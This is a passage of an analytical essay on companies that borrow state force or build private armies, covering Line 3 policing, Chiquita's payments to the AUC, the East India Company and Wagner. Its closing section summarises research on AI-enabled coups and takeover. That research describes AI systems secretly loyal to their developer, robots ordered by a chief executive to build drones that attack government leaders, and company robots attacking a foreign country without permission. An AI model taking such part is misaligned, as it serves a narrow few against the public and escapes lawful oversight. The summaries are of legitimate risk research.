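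### Minnesota's escrow account

Enbridge wanted to replace an old, corroding pipeline with a new one that was about 340 miles long and had twice the capacity. When the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission first approved the project in June 2018, commissioner John Tuma proposed that Enbridge pay for the policing. "As you know, up in North Dakota they were overwhelmed," he said, as quoted in the Star Tribune's *Enbridge shells out $750K to law enforcement for Line 3 protest costs*. Enbridge agreed to put $250,000 into an escrow account, from which a third party would pay out money under agreed rules, and to refill it as needed with no upper limit.

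Under the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Reissuance Notice* (2020), a local government had to look for state or federal money before sending an itemised request for reimbursement to a public safety liaison. It could claim only for extra services that it had provided as a direct result of the construction, such as traffic control, emergency services and "maintaining the peace in and around the construction site". In practice state agencies claimed too, and an account manager hired by the state decided which invoices to pay.

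The same order that made it easier for Enbridge to borrow state force also made it harder for the company to hire private security. Enbridge needed each county sheriff's approval for its security plans, or the commission's if a sheriff refused. It had to obey the licensing law for private guards and avoid "counterinsurgency tactics or misinformation campaigns" designed to interfere with lawful protest. The commissioners probably had TigerSwan in mind, since its leaked reports had compared the Dakota Access protesters to jihadist fighters.

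Reporters for Grist and a partner organisation reviewed more than 350 records from the account. Enbridge paid $8.6m to 97 public agencies and a handful of private and nonprofit groups. More than $5m covered wages, meals, lodging, mileage and other costs of responding to protests during construction. Equipment cost more than $1.3m, as did planning, which included dozens of training sessions. Nearly $250,000 went towards responding to human trafficking and sexual violence linked to the project, including two police stings that caught four pipeline workers.

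The commission had allowed agencies to buy only personal protective equipment through the account, to try to stop them from stocking up on gear. The account manager decided that handcuffs counted as protective equipment but tear gas did not. Enbridge could still pay for training in how to use tear gas, some of it from a manufacturer, and for more than $260,000 in gas masks and attachments. The manager also turned down a $27,000 request from the Hubbard County attorney, who wanted Enbridge to pay for prosecuting protesters.

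A day of policing cost little. On 9 January 2021, about 200 protesters marched to a construction site in Aitkin County, and at least four agencies later collected a little over $17,000 for sending nearly 40 officers, or roughly $430 per officer. That is about half the hypothetical $800 in the worked example. On 7 June, officers from at least 13 departments detained 186 people at a pump station. The bill was over $79,000, not counting equipment and training that Enbridge had already funded.

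### A saving for taxpayers or a reason to police

Enbridge said the account relieved local communities of a financial burden and that the company had no part in deciding claims. Aitkin County's sheriff, Dan Guida, also said it had spared taxpayers the cost, and added that his officers had not known about the reimbursement plan. The Center for Protest Law & Litigation, whose lawyers defended protesters, argued that the account in effect privatised the police and encouraged them to wrongly charge hundreds of people.

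Both sides could be right about the money, because it spared taxpayers by making extra policing free to the county. A sheriff who has to pay for a patrol from his own budget must weigh it against burglaries and car crashes, but he has less reason to do so if someone else will reimburse him. A county that can't afford the overtime also has a good reason to refuse a company's request for police, and the account removed that reason along the whole route.

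The invoices suggest that some departments responded to this. Cass County had fewer mass demonstrations than some other places, but its sheriff's office ran up more than $900,000 in response costs, more than any other county or city. One invoice described a "proactive" safety patrol. The money the office received equalled more than 10% of its 2021 budget. Other deputies watched a protest camp on private land in Hubbard County, and one of that county's invoices included intelligence from an Enbridge employee about where groups of protesters had gone.

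Other evidence suggests that reimbursement was not what motivated the sheriffs. Clearwater County, where the pipeline crosses the Mississippi and protesters gathered repeatedly, billed nothing, although 20 agencies that helped its sheriff submitted bills. Some sheriffs were buying riot gear and running crowd-control training in 2016 and 2017, before Tuma had proposed the account, so the account can't have been their reason for starting. Hubbard County's sheriff, Cory Aukes, told Grist that "Enbridge is a big taxpayer" and that it would be an injustice not to support the company. If other sheriffs felt the same, Enbridge would have had much of their help without an escrow account.

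The Minnesota Department of Natural Resources is a harder case, because it regulated Line 3's effects on soil and water and also has its own police. It received more money than any other agency, $2.2m according to the Star Tribune's *DNR files $2.2M bill for policing during Enbridge Line 3 construction*. Dozens of its conservation officers, who normally deal with poachers, trained in crowd control. The department denied any conflict of interest. It and the state's pollution agency charged Enbridge more than $11m in penalties for construction damage, more than the whole reimbursement account paid out, which doesn't suggest that the department had been bought. But critics noted that the department took months to tell the public about the first of several punctured aquifers.

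### What the courts said

Prosecutors filed 967 criminal cases over the Line 3 protests. In several, defence lawyers argued that the account had biased the police and prosecutors and so violated the defendants' right to due process. By September 2023 that argument had "failed to sway any judge", according to the Center for Media and Democracy, which had worked on the invoices with Grist. Most of the cases collapsed anyway, some for lack of probable cause and others through negotiated agreements.

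Judge Leslie Metzen came closest to discussing the reimbursements. In September 2023 she dismissed misdemeanor charges against three Anishinaabe women, including the activist Winona LaDuke, over the January march in Aitkin County. She relied on a seldom-used law that lets a judge drop a case in the interest of justice, and wrote that to criminalise the women's behaviour "would be the crime". She mentioned that Enbridge had reimbursed much of the county's cost, but only to show how little harm the protest had done.

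Judges did act against specific actions by sheriffs and prosecutors. In July 2021, Hubbard County judge Jana Austad ordered Sheriff Aukes to stop blocking access to land that protesters were using, according to MPR News' *Judge issues restraining order against Minnesota sheriff in ongoing dispute* (2021). A federal appeals court later revived a lawsuit in which a protester accused Aukes and his deputy of using painful holds to move him, according to Unicorn Riot's *Federal Court Ruling Limits Police Qualified Immunity*.

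In 2025 Minnesota's appeals court threw out two protesters' convictions from Aitkin County. In one case, the court doubted that the gathering had been unlawful, since its only effects were some traffic congestion and a work delay that stemmed from a company policy (KAXE, *MN appeals court reverses Aitkin County convictions*, 2025). In the other, the court cited at least five instances of misconduct by the prosecutor, and the state attorney general's office conceded that there had been some (KAXE, *Court reverses Line 3 protester conviction, citing prosecutor misconduct*, 2025).

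Courts thus left the account alone but corrected some of the policing it paid for. Apart from the order about the blockade, most of these corrections came after Enbridge had finished the pipeline in autumn 2021, and none cost the company anything.

### What the companies and the public paid

| | Dakota Access | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Public agencies' known costs | $38m | At least $8.6m |
| Company's payment | $15m, afterwards | $8.6m, as agencies claimed |
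| Approximate cost of the pipeline | $3.8bn | $4bn |
| Company's payment as a share of that cost | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Enbridge paid every claim that the account manager approved, but nobody has added up the remaining public costs, which include rejected claims, Clearwater County's own policing, and the prosecutors and courts that handled 967 cases. The Minnesota and North Dakota columns also differ in scale, and the Minnesota police had four years to prepare after seeing what happened in North Dakota.

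Both companies paid little compared with what they stood to lose. Interest on $4bn at 5% is about $550,000 a day, so the whole escrow account cost Enbridge about as much as 16 days' interest on an unfinished pipeline. The Chicago railroads had made a similar bargain in 1894.

### Energy Transfer's suit against Greenpeace

Energy Transfer kept using the state's power, through the courts, after the protest camps were gone. A civil court can order a defendant to pay, and state officers can seize its property if it doesn't. A firm that wins such a case borrows that power, as the railroads did when they relied on injunctions against strikers. Energy Transfer first sued the environmental group Greenpeace in federal court in 2017, under an anti-racketeering law. After a judge dismissed that case in 2019, the company sued again in a North Dakota state court.

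Energy Transfer argued that Greenpeace had trained, supplied and paid protesters who trespassed and damaged property, and had spread false claims about the pipeline that frightened the company's banks. Greenpeace replied that the Standing Rock Sioux had led the protests and that its own part was small. It called the case an attempt to use legal costs to silence critics.

The trial took place in Morton County, where much of the protest had happened, and Greenpeace doubted that a local jury could be impartial. On 27 February 2025, soon after the trial began, three Greenpeace organisations asked the state's Supreme Court to step in. The North Dakota Supreme Court (2025) refused six days later without giving reasons. On 19 March the jury found all three liable and awarded Energy Transfer about $667m. That October Judge James Gion cut the award to about $345m, partly because some damages duplicated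 others. He moved to make the reduced sum final in February 2026, and Greenpeace said it would seek a new trial and, if that failed, appeal to the state's Supreme Court. Greenpeace International has also sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands, under European rules against lawsuits meant to silence critics.

The lawsuit against Greenpeace is not a clear case of borrowed force. Anyone with a grievance may sue, and if the jury was right about what Greenpeace did, Energy Transfer used the courts for their proper purpose. The company did not choose the judge or pay the jurors, but it could afford to keep a case going for eight years, which many of its opponents could not. The reduced award is 23 times what Energy Transfer gave North Dakota for the police, so the company will have made a large profit from borrowing force if it ever collects the money.

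## Three exceptions to the pattern

Energy Transfer and Enbridge worked in states where the police would come when called. The three exceptions relied on armed men outside any state's regular forces. The East India Company built an army in India, the fruit company Chiquita paid an illegal militia in Colombia, and the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin built the Wagner Group, a mercenary force that fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries.

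### A trading company with 250,000 soldiers

The East India Company received its royal charter on 31 December 1600, according to the World History Encyclopedia. The charter gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1661 Charles II added the right to send soldiers to its forts and to make war on non-Christian rulers, so the Company never risked punishment at home just for having an army.

The East India Company's forces began as a few men guarding its trading posts. The National Army Museum dates their growth to the 1740s, when Britain's rivalry with France spread to India. According to Yadav's *Evolution of the British Indian Army*, the Company first brought soldiers from Britain but found this inconvenient and costly. It then recruited Indians, known as sepoys, and organised them on European lines.

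Borrowing the Crown's army was possible but slow. A ship took about six months to reach India, so a regiment might arrive a year after the Company requested it. The Company also couldn't count on an Indian government, because the Mughal Empire was breaking up. It still borrowed Crown regiments when it could, some for a fee, and from 1788 an act of Parliament made it pay for royal troops that ministers thought India needed.

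The Company had three armies, one for each of its main bases. *Indian Army*, an encyclopedia article, gives their size at two dates.

| Army | Men in 1763 | Men in 1805 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal | 6,680 | 64,000 | 9.6 times |
| Madras | 9,000 | 64,000 | 7.1 times |
| Bombay | 2,550 | 26,500 | 10.4 times |
| Total | 18,230 | 154,500 | 8.5 times |

The Company's army eventually grew to more than 250,000 men, according to Cartwright's *The Armies of the East India Company*. Trading profits could not have paid for so many. In August 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Most of this revenue was a tax on land, so Indian farmers were now paying for the army that kept the Company in power over them. Robert Clive, who governed Bengal for the Company, told its directors to expect a clear gain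 of about £1.65m a year.

This solved a problem that ruined many of the Company's rivals. Scroll.in's *Statistics can beat guns, or, how the English won* argues that tax collection mattered more than fighting skill, because the Company could pay its soldiers regularly and the Nawab of Bengal could not. When his general Mir Jafar betrayed him to the Company in 1757, the Nawab's unpaid soldiers saw little wrong with betraying him too. The Company's troops were also better trained and armed, and at Buxar in 1764 about 7,000 of them beat an army of nearly 40,000.

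But Bérubé (2020) writes in *The East India Company, British Fiscal-Militarism and Violence in India, 1765-1788* that the *diwani* also burdened the Company with the economic, judicial and military responsibilities of a territorial empire. Its wars grew more expensive, a famine devastated Bengal in 1769–70, and the directors had raised the dividend based on Clive's forecast. When a banking crisis hit London in 1772, the Company could not meet its debts. Parliament lent it £1.4m the next year and took some control over its government of India in return. In 1784 a second act gave a board of ministers oversight of its political and military affairs.

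The Company was also becoming less of a firm. An act of 1833 ended its trade and guaranteed its shareholders a 10.5% dividend from Indian taxes. When its army was at its largest, the Company had no goods to protect and governed India on Britain's behalf.

In 1857 most of the Bengal army's Indian regiments mutinied, or their officers disarmed them for fear that they would. The soldiers believed that new rifle cartridges were greased with cow and pig fat, which would defile Hindus and Muslims alike, and they had older grievances over pay, promotion and the annexation of Awadh, where many of them came from. The army had recruited heavily from upper-caste Hindus of one region, and their sense of fraternity helped them in revolt as much as in battle.

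The Company could not put the rebellion down alone. Royal troops did much of the fighting, together with loyal Indian regiments and new recruits from Punjab. In 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territory and its army, the largest private army in history, to the Crown. The shareholders lost little, because Indian taxpayers bore the cost of the war and the dividend continued until the government bought the shareholders out in 1874.

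### What Chiquita paid for

Chiquita had no charter and almost no armed force of its own. Its predecessor, the United Fruit Company, had borrowed state force in the same part of Colombia. In December 1928 Colombian soldiers fired on striking banana workers at Ciénaga, near Santa Marta. The general in command admitted to 47 deaths, and other estimates run to more than 1,000. By the late 1980s left-wing guerrillas controlled the banana districts, and the army could not protect the company's farms.

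So the company paid whoever was in control. From about 1989 to 1997 it gave money to two rebel groups, the FARC and the ELN, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2007). In 1997 the general manager of Banadex, Chiquita's Colombian subsidiary, met Carlos Castaño. Castaño led the United Self-Defense Forces of Colombia (AUC), an alliance of right-wing militias that killed suspected rebel supporters and other civilians. He said the AUC was about to drive the FARC out of the Urabá region and told the manager where to send payments.

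Over the next seven years Banadex made more than 100 payments worth over $1.7m, or roughly $250,000 a year. This was a trivial expense for Chiquita, whose revenue was $2.6bn in 2003. At first Banadex usually wrote cheques to *convivirs*, private security companies that the Colombian government had licensed to help the police and army. The AUC used some of them as fronts. The *convivirs* never supplied any guards, dogs or fences, though Chiquita recorded the money as "security payments".

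From June 2002, Chiquita paid the AUC around Santa Marta in cash, using a procedure that senior executives had set up. A Banadex officer signed a cheque made out to him, he or a colleague cashed it, and the colleague delivered the money. The company withheld income tax on these sums as if they were salary. This made the officer look richer on paper, which increased his risk of being kidnapped.

The United States had listed the AUC as a terrorist organisation on 10 September 2001, which made it a crime for an American company to pay the group even if Colombian officials overlooked it. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, Chiquita's payments had come before a court much harder to subvert than one in Urabá.

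The company disclosed the payments to American prosecutors in April 2003 and pleaded guilty in March 2007. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chiquita Brands International Pleads Guilty to Making Payments* (2007) announced a $25m fine and five years' probation. CBS News' *Chiquita Fined $25M For Funding Terrorists* called it the largest fine ever under American counterterrorism laws and reported that prosecutors had decided not to charge ten executives involved. Judge Royce Lamberth, who also presided over much of the ExxonMobil case, approved the plea deal in September 2007.

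The fine was almost 15 times what Chiquita had paid the AUC, but a quarter of the legal maximum, which was twice the company's gain. The two sides agreed that Banadex had made a profit of at most $49.4m between the terrorist listing and January 2004. In roughly that period, Chiquita paid the AUC $825,000, or about 1.7 cents for every dollar of profit.

### A threat or a business decision

Chiquita has always said that it was the AUC's victim. "The threats were very real," its spokesman Michael Mitchell said in the Los Angeles Times' *Chiquita fined for Colombia payments*, adding that employees had been killed. If he was right, the company was paying a racketeer, in Tilly's sense, rather than hiring force.

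Much of the evidence supports this. American prosecutors themselves wrote that Castaño had sent an "unspoken but clear message" that Banadex's people and property could be harmed if it refused to pay. The earlier payments to the FARC and the ELN suggest that the company bought off whichever armed group held the land, since a firm looking for guards would not hire both sides of a war. The payments also did not provide the company with guards. When the company went to the Department of Justice in 2003, officials said the payments were illegal but acknowledged that whether to continue them was a complicated question.

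But a threat explains the first payment better than the later ones. In February 2003 Chiquita's outside lawyers told it to stop paying immediately. In their March notes they wrote, "Duress defense can wear out through repetition", and called staying in harm's way a business decision. In April a director proposed considering withdrawal from Colombia. According to the lawyers' notes, one senior officer summed up his view and a director's as "just let them sue us, come after us". Chiquita made 20 more payments, worth over $300,000, after confessing to the Department of Justice.

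Chiquita then sold Banadex in June 2004, four months after the last payment. The sale is probably the best evidence against the company's defence, because Castaño's threats to managers on a banana farm could not force Chiquita to keep owning the farm. The company seems to have faced real extortion as a condition of staying, and to have stayed because Banadex was its most profitable banana-producing operation.

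In a separate New Jersey lawsuit, relatives of murdered trade unionists, banana workers and activists make a graver accusation. They allege that Chiquita armed and supported terrorist groups to keep its profitable control of the banana regions, according to Shore News Network's *Chiquita Brands accused of funding South American terrorism*. If they can prove it, the AUC was doing for the company what the Colombian army had done in 1928. The guilty plea establishes that Chiquita paid the AUC and knew whom it was paying, but not that it asked for anyone to be attacked.

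### Verdicts in Florida and Colombia

Hundreds of families sued after the guilty plea, and the first trial took place in Florida in 2024, seventeen years after the plea. In June the jury found that Chiquita had knowingly given the AUC "substantial assistance" that created a foreseeable risk of harm. Fruitnet reported that the jury also found the company had not shown that it made the payments to avert harm to itself. The jury awarded $38.3m to the families of eight victims.

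Chiquita argued that Colombian law capped damages at $52,000 a claim, which would have cut the total to about $416,000, or 1% of the award. Judge Kenneth Marra ruled that no such limit would protect an American corporation, and he entered judgment for the full sum in October, according to Southeast AgNet (2024).

Chiquita appealed. At a hearing on 30 January 2026, two of the judges asked whether the jurors had received the wrong instructions on causation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chiquita Paramilitary Verdict Hangs Over Choice-of-Law Clash* (2026). Chiquita wanted a "but-for" test, under which the families would have to show that the killings would not have happened without its money. The trial court had accepted a looser test of substantial assistance. In *The 11th Circuit Casts Doubt on Terrorism Jury Verdict* (2026), Freshfields said the judges might well reverse the verdict and that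 it expected their decision later in the year.

The choice of test matters well beyond this case. An armed group with many funders would usually have killed the same people without any one funder's money, so each funder could escape liability under a strict but-for test. Hiring force would then carry a much lower expected penalty than building it, because a firm that commands its own gunmen can't argue that other funders would have kept them going.

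Even if the award stands, Chiquita may have gained more than it lost. Discounted at 5% a year, the $38.3m award in 2024 was worth about $14m in 2004. Adding the $25m fine gives $39m, less than the $49.4m that Banadex earned after the terrorist listing. But the $49.4m overstates what Chiquita gained by staying, since it could have sold Banadex sooner, and the comparison leaves out two decades of legal fees. The other claims could also reverse the result, because the Florida jury had decided claims over only eight deaths.

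Colombia prosecuted individuals. In July 2025 a court there convicted seven former executives of financing the paramilitaries and sentenced them to just over 11 years in prison. They appealed to the Superior Tribunal of Antioquia, and a verdict in the United States has since given them a new argument. On 15 January 2026 a jury in Alabama found that the lawyer Terrence Collingsworth had bribed witnesses against Drummond, an American coal company, and awarded Drummond $256m, according to El Espectador's *Corte en EE.UU. falla a favor de Drummond*. Semana's *Testigos prepago* reported that Chiquita's lawyers now accuse Collingsworth of paying witnesses in their case too, including Raúl Hasbún, a former paramilitary commander and the prosecution's main witness.

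If the accusation is true, it could weaken the evidence of an alliance between the company and the AUC, but it would have little effect on the evidence of the payments, which comes from Chiquita's own accounts, lawyers' notes and guilty plea.

### Wagner and its state money

Wagner differs from the other two because the state was its best customer. Prigozhin, who had grown rich on catering contracts with the Kremlin and the army, founded Wagner around 2014. Russian law forbids mercenary work, and for years the government denied any connection with the group.

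*Mercenaries and War* (McFate, 2019) describes how Wagner could serve a business and a government at once. Syria's government offered oil and mining rights to companies that recaptured land from terrorists. Evro Polis, a Russian firm that the US Treasury said Prigozhin controlled, used Wagner to take oil fields in central Syria from Islamic State. In February 2018, about 500 Wagner fighters with tanks and artillery attacked a gas plant that American special forces were defending. They kept fighting for four hours under air strikes.

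No police force could have captured those fields for Prigozhin. The Russian army could have, but the government would have had to answer for the casualties, and the army had no reason to give him what it captured. Wagner suited both the government and Prigozhin while its wars were small and far away.

The war in Ukraine made Wagner much larger. American officials estimated in December 2022 that it had 50,000 men there, 40,000 of them convicts. Prigozhin had recruited the convicts in person by promising them pardons, which only President Vladimir Putin could grant. On 27 June 2023 Putin publicly told soldiers at the Kremlin that the state had given Wagner about 86bn roubles, or roughly $1bn, in wages and bonuses between May 2022 and May 2023. He added that Prigozhin's catering business had earned another 80bn roubles from feeding the army.

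Putin was speaking three days after a mutiny and had a reason to make Prigozhin look ungrateful. But the admission also embarrassed him, since his government had spent years denying the link, which makes it easier to believe. Almost no firm could have come close to affording a private army of this size. For 50,000 men, the state's wage bill alone came to about $20,000 a man, not counting weapons and ammunition, most of which the army supplied.

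The mutiny began with a dispute over command. For months Prigozhin had accused the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, of withholding shells from his men. On 10 June the ministry ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's control of Wagner. He refused. On 23 June he claimed that the army had attacked one of his camps, and by the next morning his men had occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don.

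A Wagner column then drove to within about 200 km of Moscow and shot down several military aircraft on the way, killing their crews. Putin called it treason. Prigozhin turned the column round that evening, after the president of Belarus brokered a deal that dropped the charges against him and let him leave Russia.

Prigozhin died on 23 August, when his private jet crashed north of Moscow with nine other people aboard, including Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin. American officials thought an explosion had brought it down. The Kremlin denied involvement, and no public inquiry has settled the matter.

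### Why soldiers turn on a paymaster

Four years before the mutiny, McFate had defended mercenaries against their reputation for treachery. That reputation comes largely from Niccolò Machiavelli, who organised Florence's defences and saw ten of its mercenary captains change sides in 1505. McFate blames Machiavelli for managing them badly. He cites the English captain Sir John Hawkwood as a counterexample. Hawkwood served Florence for more than two decades until his death in 1394, and the city honoured him with a monument in its cathedral. McFate adds that some American mercenaries won't work for Russia, China or Iran at any price.

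Wagner partly supports his view. Its men had fought where the Kremlin wanted for nine years, often with terrible losses. They mutinied when the defence ministry tried to take the force away from its founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, so late wages can't have been the only cause. A commander who owns a private army has an interest in preserving it that his customer doesn't share. The state paid the men, but they had fought for months beside Prigozhin's officers, and when the state and the officers gave different orders, thousands followed the officers.

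The East India Company's soldiers had divided loyalties of another kind. Its European officers in Bengal resigned together in 1766 when Clive cut their allowances, and officers in Madras rebelled over pay and other grievances in 1809. Indian soldiers mutinied at Vellore in 1806 and at Barrackpore in 1824, chiefly over dress rules and the conditions of foreign service, and most of the Bengal army mutinied in 1857. Regular pay had won the Company soldiers whom the Nawab lost, but it could not resolve their concerns about their religion or their home villages.

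That makes five mutinies in 91 years, or about one every 18 years, and the list is not complete. The invented figures for a private force assumed a 2% yearly chance of disloyalty, or one case in 50 years. Most of the Company's mutinies were small and did little damage, so the expected loss in those figures may not have been far off, even though the Company lost everything except the dividend because of the 1857 mutiny.

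Chiquita had a different problem, because the AUC never promised it loyalty. The company could not dismiss or sue Castaño, and he could raise his price whenever he liked, though he seems to have kept it low. A militia that wants monthly payments has reason to leave the farm in business, as in Bates, Greif and Singh's model. Machines would have no villages or captains of their own, but somebody would still have to build and maintain them.

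### How states take private armies back

Britain, Colombia and Russia each acted faster than the Tudors did against the lords' retinues. All three relied heavily on bargaining to get armed men to change employers or go home.

Britain simply transferred the Company's regiments to the Crown, but even that provoked trouble. In 1859 thousands of the Company's European soldiers protested that the government could not transfer them without their consent or a new enlistment bounty. The government was poorly placed to be strict with men who had just helped suppress a mutiny, so it gave way and offered them discharge. About 10,000 accepted.

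Colombia offered the AUC's leaders shorter sentences if they disarmed, and the group began disarming in 2003. One of its commanders, Salvatore Mancuso, later served a long sentence in the United States for drug trafficking. A Colombian court then sentenced him to 40 years for 117 crimes, which it could cut to eight if he helped his victims, according to The Independent's *Colombian warlord to serve 40 years in prison*. But other right-wing militias took the AUC's place. One of them, the Gulf Clan, has about 10,000 fighters and has been holding peace talks with the government. Disbanding the AUC did not remove the weakness that let it form, and an armed group might still ask a banana company in Urabá for money today.

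Putin told Wagner's men they could sign with the defence ministry, go home or move to Belarus. By mid-July 2023 the ministry said Wagner had handed over more than 2,000 pieces of military equipment. After Prigozhin's death, the ministry set up the Africa Corps to take over his African business, and many of his former fighters joined it. In June 2025 Wagner announced that it was leaving Mali, but the Africa Corps stayed.

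Each of the three governments moved against a private force once it had become more dangerous than useful. They did not do so out of a principled objection to private force, since London had licensed the Company's army for nearly two centuries, Colombia had licensed some of the AUC's fronts, and Moscow had paid Wagner's wages.

### Whether these firms really did without the state

The East India Company's conduct in India fits the claim that firms build force mainly where states can neither punish nor help them. But its ties to the British state meant it was hardly private. It had the Crown's permission, relied on the Crown's regiments, needed a loan from Parliament to survive, and obeyed a board of ministers for its last 74 years in power. It might be closer to the deputies of Chicago in 1894 than to a modern firm's guards, though its authority came from a charter rather than a badge.

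Chiquita is a truer exception, because neither government had authorised it to pay the AUC, even if the *convivirs* made some of the cheques look lawful. How much the case tells us depends on whether the extortion claim is true. If Chiquita paid only because it had to, it did not choose between hiring and borrowing force. If it paid by choice, it did so in a region where the state had lost control and its own courts did nothing for years, roughly as in the weak-state version of the cost example. Both possibilities are consistent with the claim that powerful firms usually borrow state force, so the case is a weak test of it.

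McFate challenges the pattern more broadly. He writes that multinational companies, above all in mining and oil, have become the biggest new clients of mercenaries because they are tired of corrupt or inept local forces. His example of Freeport using the security company Triple Canopy in Papua is weak, since Freeport's own guards there are unarmed. His other examples fit the pattern more than they challenge it. China's national oil company hired guards in South Sudan during a civil war. Shipping lines put armed teams on vessels in pirate waters, where the nearest navy may be a day away, and the industry seeks an international certificate to show that it is respectable.

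He also mentions Ihor Kolomoisky, a Ukrainian billionaire and provincial governor whose armed men occupied the headquarters of a state oil-pipeline company in March 2015. Ukraine was then fighting a war in the east and depended partly on volunteer battalions that Kolomoisky had helped to pay for. The president removed him from office within a week, so even a weakened state could still punish him for using force in the capital.

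Wagner fits the pattern least well. Although Russia in 2023 was not a weak state and had a large army and police force, Prigozhin kept tanks and tens of thousands of men under his own command. The Kremlin could have punished him but chose not to, because Wagner was fighting its wars. The punishment a firm can expect therefore depends on what the government wants as well as what it can do. For Prigozhin, it fell almost to nothing while he was useful in Syria and Bakhmut, and rose again within a day when his column turned north from Rostov.

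## Whether AI would make a private force cheap and loyal

Every force described so far relied on people who could refuse an order, go home or follow somebody else. Colorado's first guardsmen asked to return to their jobs, the East India Company's soldiers mutinied at least five times, and Wagner's men drove towards Moscow for the man who had recruited them. Several writers on artificial intelligence expect machines to end this dependence on willing soldiers. A firm with such machines would save most of its guards' pay and no longer have to fear that the guards might turn on it.

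### Soldiers who cannot refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, argues that even a dictator needs enough soldiers, officials and workers on his side. Their reluctance to carry out cruel or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power. AI that could do all their jobs would remove this check if it were loyal only to the ruler.

According to the report, machines would probably not be loyal in this way by default, because armies and governments would face pressure to buy systems that follow the law as well as orders. But leaders have an obvious interest in obedient machines, and it is hard to specify what a machine should do when its orders, the law and ordinary morality conflict. In one of the report's imagined cases, an AI company trains a system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits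 too, but managers reply that these would harm productivity. The system will then do unethical things that are legal, including some that could make a later coup possible. In another case, an army rushes to buy robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when they conflict.

A firm that wants its gates cleared needs far fewer soldiers than a president who wants to dissolve a parliament, but AI would help it in the same way. Large forces need captains, and Kohn described how captains set up on their own. Machines could take orders directly from head office, without captains. Skaperdas's worry that armed guards will demand more than robbers would have taken is also much weaker if the guards want nothing for themselves.

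Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a similar point about governments in a January 2026 essay, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes extensively in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei wrote that autocracies need people to carry out their orders and that people often refuse to be as inhumane as their rulers would like, but that AI would have no such limits. A month later, in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he imagined an army of 10 million drones controlled by one person or a few. He wanted a public conversation about "who is holding the button and who can say no". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* describes the same worry about too few "fingers on the button".

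In the interview, Amodei was talking about national armies, and he acknowledged that a democracy might one day need such a fleet. His essay called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He cited their data centres, their expertise and their daily contact with many millions of users, whom they could "brainwash", but he did not suggest that they might raise their own armies. Mowshowitz thought it curious that AI companies came only fourth on Amodei's list of actors to worry about.

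The cases since 1894 suggest that a shortage of willing men seldom stopped firms from using force. The Chicago railroads found 3,600 deputies within days, and Colorado's mine companies had hundreds of armed guards before the strike began. A general who plans a coup has to persuade soldiers to turn on their own government, whereas a firm can usually recruit men who have never met the strikers they will face. The firms had more trouble afterwards, when crowds fought back, guards killed people, and governments or courts took notice. Obedient machines would not solve those problems, although they would matter to a firm that wanted a force as large as Wagner.

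### Exclusive access to the best AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* also warns of exclusive access, where a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. Such AI might design weapons, plan campaigns or break into computer systems better than any human expert. If everyone had it, rivals could keep one another in check.

The report predicts that the number of leading AI companies will shrink. It cites an estimate that the largest training run, the computation that produces a new model, will cost over $1bn by the start of 2027. The first company whose AI can do AI research might pull far ahead of its competitors, and a government might merge several projects into one for security. Frontier AI, the most capable systems at any time, also has many features of a natural monopoly, because it costs a lot to develop and little to supply to each additional customer.

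Lane saw the same tendency in the use of force, where it has favoured governments. A company with a monopoly on the AI that designs the best weapons might have an advantage over the state that no firm has had since the East India Company fought Indian princes.

Access could narrow inside a company too. Managers have good reasons to keep most employees away from a system that can design weapons, but a chief executive might exempt himself. Once AI does the research, the company also needs fewer human researchers, so fewer people might notice what he was doing. Companies already use new models internally for months before they release them. In April 2025, when the report came out, no rule made them publish what those models could do. California and New York have since passed laws that require more openness from the largest developers.

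An ordinary firm would not have exclusive access to AI. A mining company such as Freeport would have to buy or rent it from one of a few developers, which could refuse the order, limit what the system would do or perhaps switch it off. The company would also have to trust that the system was not secretly loyal to its developer. The argument about exclusive access therefore applies to a handful of AI companies and hardly applies to the oil, mining and fruit companies that have most often wanted guards.

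### A factory that could become an army

Forethought's report accepts that a private army would fail today. Building one takes many people a long time, so a government would notice and shut it down before it became dangerous. But it argues that AI could make the work faster and more secret, because machines could design weapons in months and then manufacture them without human workers who might talk.

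In its example, a company automates its own research, replaces its employees and raises trillions of dollars. It then legally builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones, which attack military and government leaders. The company has no private army for the government to find until the robots make the drones.

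MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also think that someone outside government could potentially build an automated military from scratch, and that a company at the technological frontier could do so very rapidly. They give this claim only two sentences, but much of their paper is about the fast industrial growth it depends on.

The estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000, roughly the price of the best ones in 2025. If the robot can do a manual job that pays $50,000 a year, and works around the clock, about five times an employee's hours, it does $250,000 worth of work a year. After $25,000 for electricity, computing, maintenance and wear, its owner keeps $225,000 a year and recovers the purchase price in less than six months. If the owner spends all the earnings on more robots, the number doubles about every six months. A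 firm that began with 500 robots would have 32,000 after three years.

The estimate assumes a robot that can fully replace a manual worker, which nobody can yet buy. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that permits and factory construction times could slow the growth, but they argue that a country willing to waive permits would soon have most of the world's industry.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine how a conflict between such firms and governments might start. By 2029 in their story, private robots mine and manufacture enough to make more robots, and the companies that own them can defend their own sites. The companies also lobby for authority to defend their home countries, but divided legislatures don't decide. Employees start to feel safer with their employer than with their government. Then foreign spy drones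 enter one company's site. The company destroys them and, without permission, attacks the country that sent them. Its own government sends in the police, the company responds with a secret cyberattack, and the government traces the attack and uses the army. Other companies become afraid, and fighting breaks out in several countries.

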